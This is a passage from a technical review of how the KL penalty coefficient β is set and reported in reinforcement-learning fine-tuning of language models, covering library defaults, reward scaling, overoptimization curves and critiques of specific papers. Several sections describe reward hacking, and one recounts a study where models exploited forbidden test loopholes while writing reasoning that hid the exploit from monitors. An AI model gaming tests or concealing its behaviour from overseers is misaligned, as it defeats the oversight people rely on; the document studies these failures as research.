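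Replacing the reference model also distorts the training log. Take two answers that start at 50 percent each, with rewards of 1 and 0 and β = 1:

| Stretch | Share of the first answer | KL from the current reference | KL from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.03 | 0.50 |

Someone who saw only the third column would think the policy was settling down.

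But the β/i rule is a poor guide to practice. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize online posts, using a separate reward model in place of human judges. With a fixed reference model, its summaries beat the human-written ones 62 percent of the time. Replacing the reference model at intervals raised this to 78 percent, and lowering β instead did not close the gap. The team attributes the gain to long stretches between replacements, which they think lead training toward answers that the reward model scores more accurately. So a moving reference can improve a model, but a reviewer can't convert its β into an equivalent β for a fixed reference.

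DeepSeek is one of several developers that change the reference model during training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) replaced it periodically because the penalty had begun to outweigh the reward and updates were shrinking. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses a moving average of the policy as its reference model, so the reference changes continually.

### How large the rewards are

Multiplying all the rewards by ten has the same effect on the best policy as dividing β by ten:

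10 × reward − 0.1 × KL = 10 × (reward − 0.01 × KL)

The 10 in front does not change which policy scores highest. Doubling the rewards in the earlier example raised the better answer's share from 73 to 88 percent, and multiplying them by ten would raise it above 99.99 percent. Readers therefore need to know the range of the rewards to interpret a published β.

Some algorithms rescale the rewards, so their original range doesn't matter. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the policy writes several answers to each question. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary, so multiplying every reward by ten changes nothing. For V3.2, DeepSeek subtracted the average but did not divide, so the same β would have meant different things in the two models.

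Dividing by the standard deviation also makes the penalty's relative strength vary from question to question. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, a policy that is right half the time has a reward standard deviation of 0.5, so dividing doubles the reward. If the policy is right 1 percent of the time, the standard deviation is about 0.1 and the reward grows tenfold. A penalty in the loss stays the same size, so relative to the reward it is about five times weaker on the harder question. The same happens on questions the policy gets right 99 percent of the time.

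Putting the penalty in the reward before this division is worse. When every answer in a group is correct, only the penalties differ, and dividing by their standard deviation cancels β, so a coefficient of 0.001 acts as strongly as a coefficient of 1. Yao and colleagues tried this placement on three models, and training collapsed in all of them. Shah and colleagues had good results with K1 in the reward, but their main experiments used an algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Neither placement is safe to recommend without knowing the algorithm.

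The way a developer collects answers can change the reward scale too. On hard problems, some developers give the policy hints so that it succeeds more often, then train it as if it had found the answers unaided. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Barke, 2026) shows that if hints make every rewarded answer α times as common, and the developer doesn't correct for this, the reward counts α times as much and the penalty is weaker by the same factor. The paper's simulations used values of α from 1/16 to 64. When α was above 1, the distorted objective kept rising, but the objective the developer had chosen peaked at around step 70 and then fell.

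### Adding up the tokens

The KL divergence for whole answers is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over the policy's answers. Some programs use the average per token instead. Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens that diverge by 0.01 nats each, and β is 0.1. Summing gives 10 nats and takes 1 point off the answer's reward, which could cancel the whole reward for being correct. Averaging gives 0.01 nats and takes off 0.001 points. A developer who averages would need β = 100 to apply the same penalty as one who sums.

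A penalty summed over tokens is also larger for long answers. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that this may keep answers from growing longer, which matters for a model that reasons at length before it replies. If the penalty is averaged over tokens instead, it is the same at any length for a given drift per token.

A reviewer should check whether the program averages the reward part of the update as well as the penalty. The GRPO formula for DeepSeek-V3.2 averages both over the tokens of each answer, so the balance between reward and penalty within an answer stays the same, and each token in a long answer counts for less.

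*CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which describes a model for materials chemistry, combines several of these details in one formula. It averages K1 over tokens and adds it to the loss as a penalty. The paper reports that the penalty limits drift in practice. But if the code differentiates the formula as printed, the reference model has no effect on the update, whatever the value of β.

Developers may also cap the logarithm of the probability ratio to reduce noise. With a cap of 5, the penalty stops growing once the policy gives a token about 148 times the probability the reference model gives it. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) shows that the cap changes the objective itself and that collecting more samples doesn't remove the difference.

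### A checklist for comparing coefficients

A run may not have a single β. DeepSeek found that different subjects needed different penalties and that mathematics sometimes went better with none. Ackermann and colleagues note that several recent developers have dropped the penalty for tasks where fixed rules check the answers. Before comparing two coefficients, even published ones, a reviewer needs the following details for both. The entries on the right describe an imaginary run.

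| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| β, and where or when it changed | 0.05 for conversation, 0 for mathematics |
| Estimator, placement and any correction | K1 in the reward, no correction |
| Reference model and replacement schedule | The model before reinforcement learning, never replaced |
| Reward range and rescaling | 0 to 1, group average subtracted, no division |
| Treatment of tokens | Summed, with answers averaging 800 tokens |
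| Cap on the log-ratio | None |
| Source of the training answers | The current policy, without hints |
| Measured KL | 12 nats per answer from the starting model, on 1,000 new prompts |

The training software's configuration file usually determines the estimator and its placement. For three popular libraries, Shah and colleagues list the options that put K1 in the reward. In VeRL, for example, one option sets the estimator and another puts the penalty in the reward, so a reviewer has to read both.

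### Why measured KL is easier to compare

Measured KL, the last row of the checklist, is the most useful for comparing runs because it reflects the combined effect of all the other choices. If K1 in the loss did not restrain the policy, or if 25 replacements allowed the policy to drift, the distance from the starting model can show it.

Measured KL is also somewhat useful as a warning sign. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that a model's divergence from its starting point, measured on the new task, predicted how much of its earlier ability it lost. In a small image-recognition task, reinforcement learning and ordinary training on examples fell on the same curve of forgetting against divergence. But *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and forgetting across its models, methods and datasets, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. Both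 studies measured lost skills, which is a separate problem from reward hacking.

A published divergence needs documentation of how it was measured. *Retaining by Doing* puts the starting model first in the divergence, while training penalties usually put the policy first, and the two orders give different values. The value also depends on the prompts, the estimator, and the length of the answers, since longer answers accumulate more divergence at the same drift per token. *EMA Policy Gradient* shows that the estimator K2, half the square of the log-ratio, gives the right gradient for a token when used in the loss but the wrong value for the divergence, so logged K2 values can misstate the distance even when the penalty works. An outsider usually can't repeat the measurement without token probabilities from both models.

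An average can also hide a large change on a few prompts. A policy that moves 50 nats on 1 percent of prompts and not at all on the rest has the same average as one that moves half a nat on every prompt.

KL divergence from the reference model also doesn't show whether a change was good. If the reference model flatters users in 20 percent of its answers and training raises that to 80 percent, the divergence due to flattery is only 0.83 nats. If training raises the use of a correct but unusual method from 1 to 90 percent, the divergence is 3.8 nats, so the useful change looks far riskier than the harmful one when judged by KL alone.

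## Choosing a level

Developers may choose β by keeping their software's default value, trying several values and keeping the best, setting a target distance from the reference model and letting the software adjust β to meet it, or calculating a value from statistics.

### Keeping the default

Many developers use ready-made training software, and any setting they don't change keeps its default value. The table compares the default KL coefficients in TRL, a popular library, with those in three other libraries and three hosted services. The library values come from Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* (for TRL), Unsloth's *Advanced Reinforcement Learning Documentation*, VeRL's *Config Explanation* and EasyDeL's source code. The service values come from Thinking Machines Lab's *Tutorial 402*, Huawei Cloud's documentation and AWS's *Hyperparameters reference*.

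| Software | Default KL coefficient | Other details |
|---|---|---|
| TRL (Hugging Face) | 0 | Records KL only if β is above 0 |
| Unsloth | 0 | Loads no reference model at 0 |
| Tinker (Thinking Machines Lab) | 0 | Advises starting at 0.05 |
| VeRL | 0.001, but switched off | Users should switch it on for GRPO |
| Huawei Cloud | 0.001, switched on | Example uses 0.01 |
| EasyDeL | 0.04 | |
| AWS, multi-turn training | No such setting | Limits each update by clipping |

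Of two developers who run GRPO with the default settings, one could therefore train with no KL penalty in TRL and the other with a β of 0.04 in EasyDeL. In VeRL, a reviewer who sees the coefficient of 0.001 but misses that the penalty is switched off would wrongly think that it applied. AWS's full list of the settings that customers can change for this kind of training doesn't include a KL penalty, so they can't add one. They can still shorten the run, which stops after 50 steps by default.

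For rewards between 0 and 1, even the larger default values of β would hardly restrain the best policy. With a penalty summed over tokens and β = 0.04, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of a full-reward answer over a zero-reward one by e^(1/β), or about 72 billion. At β = 0.001, that factor has 435 digits. Training normally stops long before the policy gets that far, so at these settings the stopping rule may do more than β to keep the policy close to the reference model.

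Hugging Face explains its default of zero by citing several studies in which GRPO worked without the penalty, after which leaving it out became common. Those studies trained models to reason, mostly on problems with checkable answers. Lambert says in *Lecture 10* that such rewards are much less prone to overoptimization than reward models are, which is a fair reason for a low β on those tasks. But TRL's trainer also accepts a reward model, and the default is zero there too. Unsloth's documentation gives a different benefit of zero, unrelated to how far the reward can be trusted. Training runs faster and needs less memory without a second model.

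A default saves a small team the work of testing, and it may suit a task like the ones the library's maintainers had in mind. But if the developer leaves it in place, the maintainers have set the level of caution without knowing the reward, the data or who will use the model. The developer may not know there was a choice. TRL's example script specifies a model, a set of mathematics problems and a reward for correct answers, but leaves out β. A reviewer should check whether the developer's configuration states the value, and ask why the developer thought it suitable.

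TRL's default also leaves no record of how far the policy moved, because the software records KL only when β is above zero. Software can log KL without applying a penalty. Lambert shows a run in another library, open-instruct, that logged the divergence throughout with β = 0. Developers who choose zero can measure the distance separately, but this requires running the reference model on a sample of answers.

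### Trying several values

A developer can instead train the model at several levels of pessimism, say β = 0, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and keep the version with the best score. This tests the settings on the actual model and data and requires no theory. But each value takes a full training run, so developers often search on a small model and reuse the result on a larger one.

The training reward is a poor score for choosing the penalty, because a smaller penalty lets the policy reach a higher reward whether or not its answers improve. Thinking Machines Lab advises users to start at 0.05 and "adjust based on reward curves". When the reward can be exploited, following that advice tends to lead to too little caution.

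Even when the reward is sound, a single score can leave out something that matters, such as how severely training collapses. Lambert describes an example from TMax, a method for training models to work in a computer terminal. A small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the team set the penalty's weight, β, to 0. A team with less computing power to spare for failed runs might have seen the same evidence and kept the penalty.

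Luck also affects which setting scores highest, as it did with option C in the three-option example. If six settings are equally good and each measured score has a standard error of one point, the highest score will be about 1.3 points too high on average. Testing the chosen setting again, with new prompts and a new training run, gives a fairer estimate of its benefit.

### Aiming for a fixed distance

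Early work on language models often set a target KL divergence instead of β. Lambert traces this to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, a 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues, who let a small program called a controller adjust β during training:

error = (measured KL − target KL) / target KL, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2

new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

β rises while the policy is farther from the reference model than the target distance and falls while it is closer, like a Lagrange multiplier that enforces a limit.

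In the earlier example with two equally likely answers, doubling the rewards to 2 and 0 while leaving β at 1 moved the policy from 0.11 to 0.33 nats. With a target of 0.11 nats, the error would be (0.33 − 0.11)/0.11 = 2, which the controller limits to 0.2. The new β is

1 × (1 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 1.02

Each update changes β by at most 2 percent, so one noisy measurement does little harm. If the policy adjusted as fast as β changed, β would reach about 1.81 after 30 updates. The error would then drop below the limit, and β would approach 2 more slowly, bringing the distance back to 0.11 nats. An older version, from 2017, doubled or halved β whenever the policy was too far from the target, which is faster but rougher.

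The controller makes experiments easier to compare because runs with different random seeds end up at about the same distance, and changing the reward scale no longer changes the caution level without anyone noticing. But someone still has to choose the target, since the update rule works equally well with a target of 0.11 nats or 50 nats. The rule also lowers β whenever the policy is under its target, even if the policy has already learned everything useful. It also needs a penalty that works. If the program puts K1 in the loss, where its average gradient is zero, the controller may keep raising β and add only noise.

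Lambert reports that developers have since gone back to a small fixed β or to none. TRL had a controller in version 0.11.4 and later deleted it, so a reviewer needs the version number to know which options the developer had. Open-instruct now uses a fixed β of 0.05. The developers of GLM-5, a Chinese model, removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement", and the Kimi models from K2 to K3 have no reference model. These developers have a more pressing problem, because in long tasks with many tool calls the policy that writes the answers can differ from the copy that training updates. Their newer safeguards limit that mismatch but do not keep the policy near its starting point.

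### Calculating a value from the data

Statistics seems to offer a less arbitrary choice. A developer could choose a familiar confidence level, such as 90 percent, which means accepting a 10 percent chance of being wrong, δ. The formula from the three-option example, √(ln(2K/δ)/2N), then gives the penalty.

The confidence level turns out to matter very little. Lowering δ from 10 percent to 0.1 percent, which is a hundred times stricter, raises B's penalty only from 0.14 to 0.21, and A still has the highest lower bound. To find where B overtakes A, let p be A's penalty. B has a quarter as many tries, so its penalty is 2p, and B wins when

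0.65 − 2p > 0.60 − p, or p < 0.05

For A's 400 tries, that requires ln(6/δ) < 2, so δ must be above 81 percent, and nobody would choose a confidence level below 19 percent. Halving the penalty, which favored B earlier, would require a δ of about 2.2, which is impossible because δ is a probability. So most of the caution comes from deciding to rank options by this kind of lower bound, and anyone who wants an intermediate penalty has to give up the formula's guarantee.

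The formula does sensibly reduce the penalty where there is more evidence, halving it when there are four times as many tries. A fixed β, by contrast, applies the same penalty per nat however much evidence there is.

However, applying the formula directly to a language model would require an impossible amount of data. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and answers of 100 tokens, the number of options, K, is 50,000 to the power of 100. Its logarithm is only about 1,082, but a penalty of 0.1 would still require about 54,000 graded tries of every possible answer. Researchers avoid this by assuming that similar answers have similar rewards. They can then prove how the error shrinks as data grow, but often without specifying the constant factor, which a developer would need to compute a penalty.

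### Choosing the radius

The same problem arises with ρ, the amount of change in the prompts that worst-case training allows for. Mandal and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 1.0 and compared the scores. The best value depended on the training method and the test:

| Training | Test | Best ρ | Score at that ρ | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | RewardBench | 0.2 | 72.9 | 72.3 |
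| Reinforcement learning | RewardBench | 0.1 | 52.3 | 48.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | MT Bench | 0.1 | 61.6 | 59.9 |
| DPO | MT Bench | 0.4 | 64.4 | 61.1 |
| DPO | HHH Alignment | 0.8 | 70.6 | 69.2 |
| DPO | New examples from the training source | 1.0 | 64.5 | 60.9 |

A developer who took the best value for the last row would do badly on HHH Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. DPO with ρ = 1 scored 64.5 on that test, below ordinary training. The same tests were also used both to choose the best values and to measure the gains, so some of the gains are probably luck. The RewardBench result for reinforcement learning comes from a single run at each value.

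Mandal and colleagues' theorems take the radius ρ as given. They show that training reaches a good solution for that radius if the batches are large enough, and that for the reward model the required size grows roughly with (1 + 2ρ)². Going from ρ = 0.2 to ρ = 1 therefore requires batches about 4.6 times as large. A developer can use this to estimate how much larger the batches must be for a larger radius, but not to decide how much change in the prompts to expect.

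A developer can base the radius on sampling error, but the result is small. Suppose prompts are either about programming or about medicine, and the developer estimates the mix from 5,000 randomly chosen prompts. With 95 percent confidence, the true share of medical prompts is within √(ln(2/0.05)/10,000), or about 0.02, of the estimate, so a radius of 0.02 would cover the error. Sorting the prompts into more types would raise it. Radii of 0.1 and above guard mainly against future changes in what people ask, which a sample of past prompts can't measure. Past changes in the mix are a better guide to those. If medical questions rose from 20 to 27 percent of the total last year, a radius of 0.07 would cover a rise of the same size this year.

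Wang and colleagues, whose radius limits errors in the reward, have the initial model answer a small set of prompts. They score the answers with both the training reward model and a stronger one, and add up the differences for each prompt to get an "initial guess" for the radius. They then tune most of the other settings on separate prompts, using the stronger model as the judge. The method needs a better judge than the one used in training. The stronger model also supplied the scores they report, so those scores may be biased toward the settings it helped to choose.

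The pilot measures errors only on the initial model's answers, while the policy later moves to less familiar ones. Wang and colleagues therefore let the radius grow:

radius = starting radius + α × KL(policy ‖ reference)

They justify this with an inequality that holds for any positive number λ:

average reward error under the policy ≤ (1/λ) × [ KL(policy ‖ reference) + ln( average of e^(λ × error) under the reference ) ]

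The second term in the brackets depends only on the reference model, so it stays fixed during training, and the limit on the error rises in proportion to the KL divergence. This supports the form of the rule but leaves the value of α open, because λ can be any positive number and nobody can compute the second term without knowing the true reward. Wang and colleagues chose α = 10 by trial, so each additional nat of KL divergence adds 10 to the radius. In both projects, the researchers used theory to decide how the radius should enter the training and experiments to choose the number.

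### When the best level depends on the goal

Even a careful experiment may not identify one best level. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), from the Chinese company Meituan and Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, tested whether a KL penalty helps a model keep an old skill while it learns a new one. The team trained three small Qwen3 models first on mathematics and then on general conversation. During the second stage, they applied the penalty only to mathematics prompts, using the mathematics-trained model as the reference. The penalty protected the old skill without directly limiting the conversational answers.

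The results for the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, were:

| Training on conversation | Mathematics average | Chat score | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 45.91 | −12.90 | 16.51 |
| No penalty | 4.11 | 73.98 | 39.04 |
| Full reverse-KL penalty | 34.35 | 61.14 | 47.75 |

"Reverse" means that the policy comes first in the divergence, as in the usual training penalty. The mathematics average is the mean percentage of correct answers on three tests, and the chat score comes from a reward model. Without a penalty, the model lost nearly all its mathematical ability. With the penalty, its mathematics average was 30.24 points higher (34.35 instead of 4.11) and its chat score was 12.84 points lower (61.14 instead of 73.98). The equally weighted average of the two scores was 8.7 points higher with the penalty.

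Now let w be the weight on chat and 1 − w the weight on mathematics. The two runs tie when

30.24 × (1 − w) = 12.84 × w

w = 30.24 / (30.24 + 12.84) = 0.70

Of these two runs, the one without the penalty is the better choice if chat gets more than about 70 percent of the weight. At 80 percent, it scores 60.0 and the run with the penalty scores 55.8. A company that sells a mathematics tutor and one that sells a conversational companion could reasonably choose differently, and the experiment can't determine whose weights should count.

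The figure of 70 percent also depends on an arbitrary unit. A reward model's scores have no natural scale, and doubling all the chat scores would lower the tie to 54 percent. The team warns against averaging the raw scores for this reason. Its main comparison rescales them so that, on each test, the model before chat training and the model trained without a penalty mark the two ends of a scale from 0 to 100. The run with the penalty then scores 68.41 in mathematics and 85.22 in chat, against 0 and 100 without it, and the tie moves to

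68.41 / (68.41 + 14.78) = 0.82

Rescaling removes the arbitrary unit, but it gives the whole loss in mathematics the same weight as the whole gain in chat, which is also a value judgment.

The chat score is uncertain. The team had another AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rate answers to 60 prompts without seeing the scores. Its ratings and the chat scores agreed on the better answer in about 75 percent of the pairs that weren't tied. A reader who doubts that the 12.84 points are a real improvement has a reason to keep the penalty, even if they give chat a high weight.

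The same β had very different effects on the larger models:

| Model size | Mathematics, no penalty | Mathematics, penalty | Chat, no penalty | Chat, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4.11 | 34.35 | 73.98 | 61.14 |
| 1.7 billion | 35.03 | 41.23 | 37.45 | 38.29 |
| 4 billion | 56.00 | 23.59 | 49.09 | 37.30 |

The penalty improved both scores at 1.7 billion parameters and worsened both at 4 billion, so however the scores are weighted, it is better to keep the penalty for the first model and drop it for the second. The team had tried β = 0.001, 0.01 and 1 on the middle model, found that 0.001 did best, and used it for all three. Since 0.001 was the smallest value they tried, a smaller one might have done better. These results are a strong reason not to assume that a level chosen on one model suits another.

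Changing the kind of penalty can help more than changing its strength. The team's method penalizes changes in how the policy divides its probability among correct answers, but does not penalize it for giving correct answers more often. The smallest model scored 36.42 in mathematics and 74.44 in chat with this method, both higher than with the ordinary penalty or no penalty. The 70 percent threshold therefore no longer matters for this model when the method is available. However, the method needs a program that can check whether an answer is correct, so it can protect mathematics much more easily than tact or good advice.

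## Testing for too little and too much caution

A team can check whether its level of caution is right by training at other levels and comparing the results on a measure other than the training reward. The evidence on too little caution is older and stronger than the evidence on too much, which often has more than one explanation.

### How quality rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured what happens when training optimizes too hard for a flawed reward. The GPT-3 models they used are now very old, but later researchers still build on their method. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons of about 90,000 pairs of answers, then trained a policy against one of these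 smaller models with no KL penalty. As training continued, the smaller model's score kept rising, but the larger model's score peaked and then fell.

The true score closely followed this formula:

true score = d × (a − b × ln d), where d = √KL

KL is the policy's divergence from the starting model, whose score counts as zero, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. The slope of the curve is a − b × ln d − b. It reaches zero when ln d = a/b − 1, so the peak is at

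d = e^(a/b − 1)

If a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak comes at d = 4.48, or about 20 nats. If b is 0.3, it comes at 106 nats, so a small improvement in the reward model can move the peak a long way. In the experiments, a was nearly the same for all the reward models, and b was smaller for the larger ones.

Dividing the formula by its peak value removes both constants. If x is the distance d divided by the distance at which the score peaks, the score as a fraction of its peak is x × (1 − ln x).

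| KL where training stops, compared with the peak | Share of the peak score |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 68% |
| One quarter | 85% |
| Half | 95% |
| Twice | 92% |
| Four times | 61% |
| 7.4 times | 0 |
| Ten times | −48% |

Near the peak, the exact level of caution hardly matters. Further away, overshooting by a given factor is worse than undershooting by the same factor. The first rows are less reliable because the formula has an infinite slope at zero, and the team doubts that it holds there.

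The same problem can arise without any training, when a program picks the highest-scoring of several answers. One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small reward model scored "A sponge" highest among ten answers. Among 100, it scored an answer about a tornado highest, which raised the reward from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the "true" score, given by a large reward model, from 0.48 to −0.34. Among 30,000, the highest-scoring answer was a pothole, which the large model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. Results for single questions are therefore much noisier than the average, and the "true" score had errors of its own.

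For this kind of selection, the formula is d × (a − b × d). The team chose it after testing up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning was never tested as strictly. The two methods also peak at very different KL divergences, so knowing a safe limit for one is little help in setting a limit for the other.

A gap between the reward and true quality doesn't prove that training has gone too far. Suppose the reward is true quality plus random noise, both follow bell curves, and the noise varies as much as the quality. An answer that scores 2 points above average is typically only 1 point better than average. Higher scores still indicate better answers, so quality rises more slowly than the reward but never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to answers unlike those the reward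 model learned from. If longer answers were better in its training data, for example, the reward model may keep favoring longer ones after extra length has stopped helping.

The team also tried several KL penalties. At a given distance from the starting model, the true score was the same with or without a penalty, so the penalty did no better than stopping early. The penalty did raise the training reward at that distance, so a developer who looked only at the reward would have thought it helped. The team cautions that the result may depend on other training settings. If it holds more widely, how far the policy moves matters more than whether a penalty or a stopping rule limits it.

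Fresh comparisons may help more than a stricter limit. If a developer divides the same total distance into k equal stretches and trains a new reward model before each, the formula predicts a gain of b × d × ln k. With b = 0.4 and d = 4.48, four stretches would add about 2.5 points to a score of 1.8. This assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances can be added together. The team expects the prediction to fail for very short stretches.

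People sometimes prefer an answer that only looks good, so their ratings can fail to reflect what they want. The experiment can't capture this important error because it uses a reward model in place of the public, and a reward model has no intentions beyond its ratings.

Methods that skip the reward model have the same weakness. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) judged quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers. The 2022 formula fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

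### More reward models help, up to a point

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested three ways of combining the scores from an ensemble of reward models. Suppose three reward models score one answer 4, 4 and 10, and another 5, 5 and 5. Averaging ranks the disputed answer higher, 6 to 5, so one mistaken reward model can still mislead the policy. Taking the lowest score ranks the other answer higher, and works as long as at least one reward model doesn't overrate the answer being scored. The third method subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average, much like the deduction that τ controls. The two cautious methods reduced overoptimization even when a quarter of the comparisons were mislabeled to roughly imitate how often human judges disagree.

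*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that reward models worked better together when their initial training on text had used different random seeds than when they differed only in their later training. Both kinds of ensemble beat a single reward model, but neither ended reward hacking, because on some answers all the reward models made similar mistakes. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that when reward models share a bias, adding more of them only brings the policy closer to the one that is best under that bias.

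Ensembles may also give up some quality. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, two ensemble methods reached peak quality scores of 0.94 and 1.00, while two ordinary methods with one reward model reached 1.20 and 1.27. These are averages over five runs of a small model with 0.5 billion parameters. But the comparison uses each method's peak, which a developer couldn't identify without a stronger judge. A fairer test would also measure how much quality each method loses after its peak, since preventing that loss is the main reason to use an ensemble.

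### DeepSeek's 400 steps

*DeepSeek-R1* describes limiting how long training used a less reliable reward. The model's second stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps. DeepSeek used rules to check answers in mathematics, programming and logic, but it used rewards based on preferences only in the last 400 steps, because it found that more steps with them could lead to reward hacking. The KL penalty's coefficient, β, was only 0.001 in the first stage, and DeepSeek kept most of that stage's settings for the second, so the 400-step limit probably restrained the policy more than the KL penalty did.

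As evidence of reward hacking, DeepSeek published a training run in which the helpfulness reward rises while results on programming contest problems fall. The pattern also fits the ordinary loss of an older skill. Human ratings of the answers' helpfulness would help to separate the two explanations, since they could have kept rising if the model had only forgotten how to program.

### A claim that caution makes hacking worse

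Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, argue that caution early in training can increase reward hacking later. They trained Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, with DPO at three values of β, then trained each version further on school mathematics problems. In this second stage, they used the average score of three reward models as the reward and measured true quality by the share of correct answers.

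To measure damage, they divided the reward and the accuracy each by its starting value and subtracted the accuracy ratio from the reward ratio. They then added up this gap over the run wherever it was positive.

| β during DPO | Damage | Average disagreement between reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

They think this happens because a larger β makes the policy's answers less varied, the reward models disagree more about those answers, and further training exploits the disagreement.

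The evidence is much weaker than it looks in the table. Three results can come in six orders, so even if β had no effect, damage would rise steadily with β one time in six. The paper is therefore wrong to claim statistical significance at the 5 percent level. The paper also reports no repeated runs, which would show how much the damage varies by chance.

The damage measure may even have created the pattern. At the smallest β, the gap fell as low as −3 million, which suggests that the program divided by a starting value close to zero. If the first measured accuracy was zero, the formula divided every later accuracy by about 0.0000001. Any correct answer would then make the gap hugely negative, and because negative gaps count as no damage, the least cautious version would have looked safe whatever its reward did. The gap was also negative most of the time, which by the paper's definition means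 that accuracy had grown more than the reward, the opposite of reward hacking.

The measurements don't support the explanation either. Entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's choices are, was between about 0.81 and 0.82 at all three settings. Sahoo and colleagues expected later training to reduce entropy most in the most cautious version, but it rose slightly in that version.

The paper's proposition states that entropy never rises as β increases, but its proof concludes that entropy never falls. Neither is true in general. If the reference model assigns two answers a probability of 50 percent each, a larger β keeps the policy closer to an even split, so its answers are more varied. If the reference model assigns one answer a probability of 99 percent and the other answer earns a higher reward, a larger β can make the policy's answers less varied. The proof is wrong because its formula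 for entropy omits the reference model's probabilities.

Finally, the team used β both in DPO and to set the KL penalty in the later training, so the most cautious version had a different penalty from the others in that training. A better test would vary only the β used in DPO and keep the later penalty fixed. With five values of β, a perfectly rising order would occur by chance once in 120 tries. Sahoo and colleagues themselves call for five to eight values and at least three runs of each.

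They also recommend keeping β below about 1.08. That figure comes from fitting a curve with three adjustable constants to three points, which they admit guarantees an exact fit, so the figure isn't a sound basis for lowering β.

### A penalty that changed the reasoning and left the hacking

A June 2026 forum post by Satvik Golechha, Sid Black and Joseph Bloom of the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) provides better evidence that a KL penalty can do harm. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of bad behavior. This works only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning it matches what the model then does.

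The team gave models programming problems that the models solved less than 2 percent of the time, and left three loopholes in the tests. The instructions described the loopholes and told the models not to use them, but any solution that passed the tests earned the reward. The models learned to use the loopholes with and without a KL penalty. With a penalty of β = 0.02, however, the reasoning was less faithful in all three runs of Olmo, an open model with 32 billion parameters. In the one comparison using Qwen2.5-32B, about 70 percent of the reasoning was unfaithful without the penalty and nearly 100 percent with it.

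The team's best explanation is that the penalty applies to the reasoning as well as the code. The reference model's reasoning usually reads like an honest attempt to solve the problem. If the policy can exploit a loophole without writing about it, mentioning the loophole adds to the penalty without increasing the reward. Two further tests fit this explanation. When the team applied the penalty only to the code, the rate of unfaithful reasoning fell by about half. When it kept the full penalty but deducted 0.5 points for unfaithful reasoning, compared with 4 points for a successful hack, the reasoning became faithful.

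Removing the penalty isn't clearly better, though. Models that described their hacks openly showed about three times as much bad behavior in other tests. Rewarding faithful reasoning may also have side effects, which the team has not yet studied.

The results also show that a low measured KL can mislead. Divergence in the reasoning was much lower in the unfaithful runs, so a reviewer who looked only at that number might have judged the worse run safer.

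The experiment used the same three loopholes throughout, which makes them easy to memorize. The team also doesn't know whether the leading developers use a KL penalty. The finding matters most for developers who rely on reading the reasoning to catch reward hacking, and it would be sensible for them to test a penalty on the answer alone.

### What a KL penalty can't repair

Wang and colleagues object to KL penalties on more general grounds. The penalty keeps the search closer to the reference model but doesn't correct errors in the reward. Suppose the reference model flatters users in 20 percent of its answers, and the reward model wrongly gives flattery a score of 1 and honesty a score of 0. The policy that maximizes the penalized reward then flatters more than the reference model at any penalty weight β, in 40 percent of its answers at β = 1, 29 percent at β = 2 and 22 percent at β = 10.

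But without the penalty, the model would flatter every time, so β = 1 still prevents about three-quarters of the harm. Wang and colleagues accept this and call the penalty a "last-resort hedge". Their objection leaves out one advantage, which is that a developer can use the penalty to limit how far training follows an error in the reward even when nobody has found the error and so can't correct it.

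A penalty limits improvement when the reward model is right. If the reward model correctly preferred honesty, training without a penalty would raise the share of honest answers from 80 to 100 percent. With β = 1 it would reach 92 percent, and with β = 10 only 82 percent. The case for a strong penalty therefore depends on how often the reward model is wrong and how bad those errors would be.

### Caution that discards good information

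Worst-case training can be too cautious in a different way. In the version that Wang and colleagues tested, an imagined opponent may change the scores of the answers to a prompt by a total of ρ. The opponent does the most harm by lowering the score of whichever answer the policy gives most often, so the policy trains on

average reward − ρ × probability of the most common answer

With two answers scored 1 and 0 and ρ = 1.5, the best policy ignores the reward model's ranking and gives each answer a 50 percent probability. The team's method, which guards against falling far behind the best alternative, gives the higher-scoring answer an 83 percent probability. They prove that if the reward model ranks the answers correctly, their method does at least as well as the standard method.

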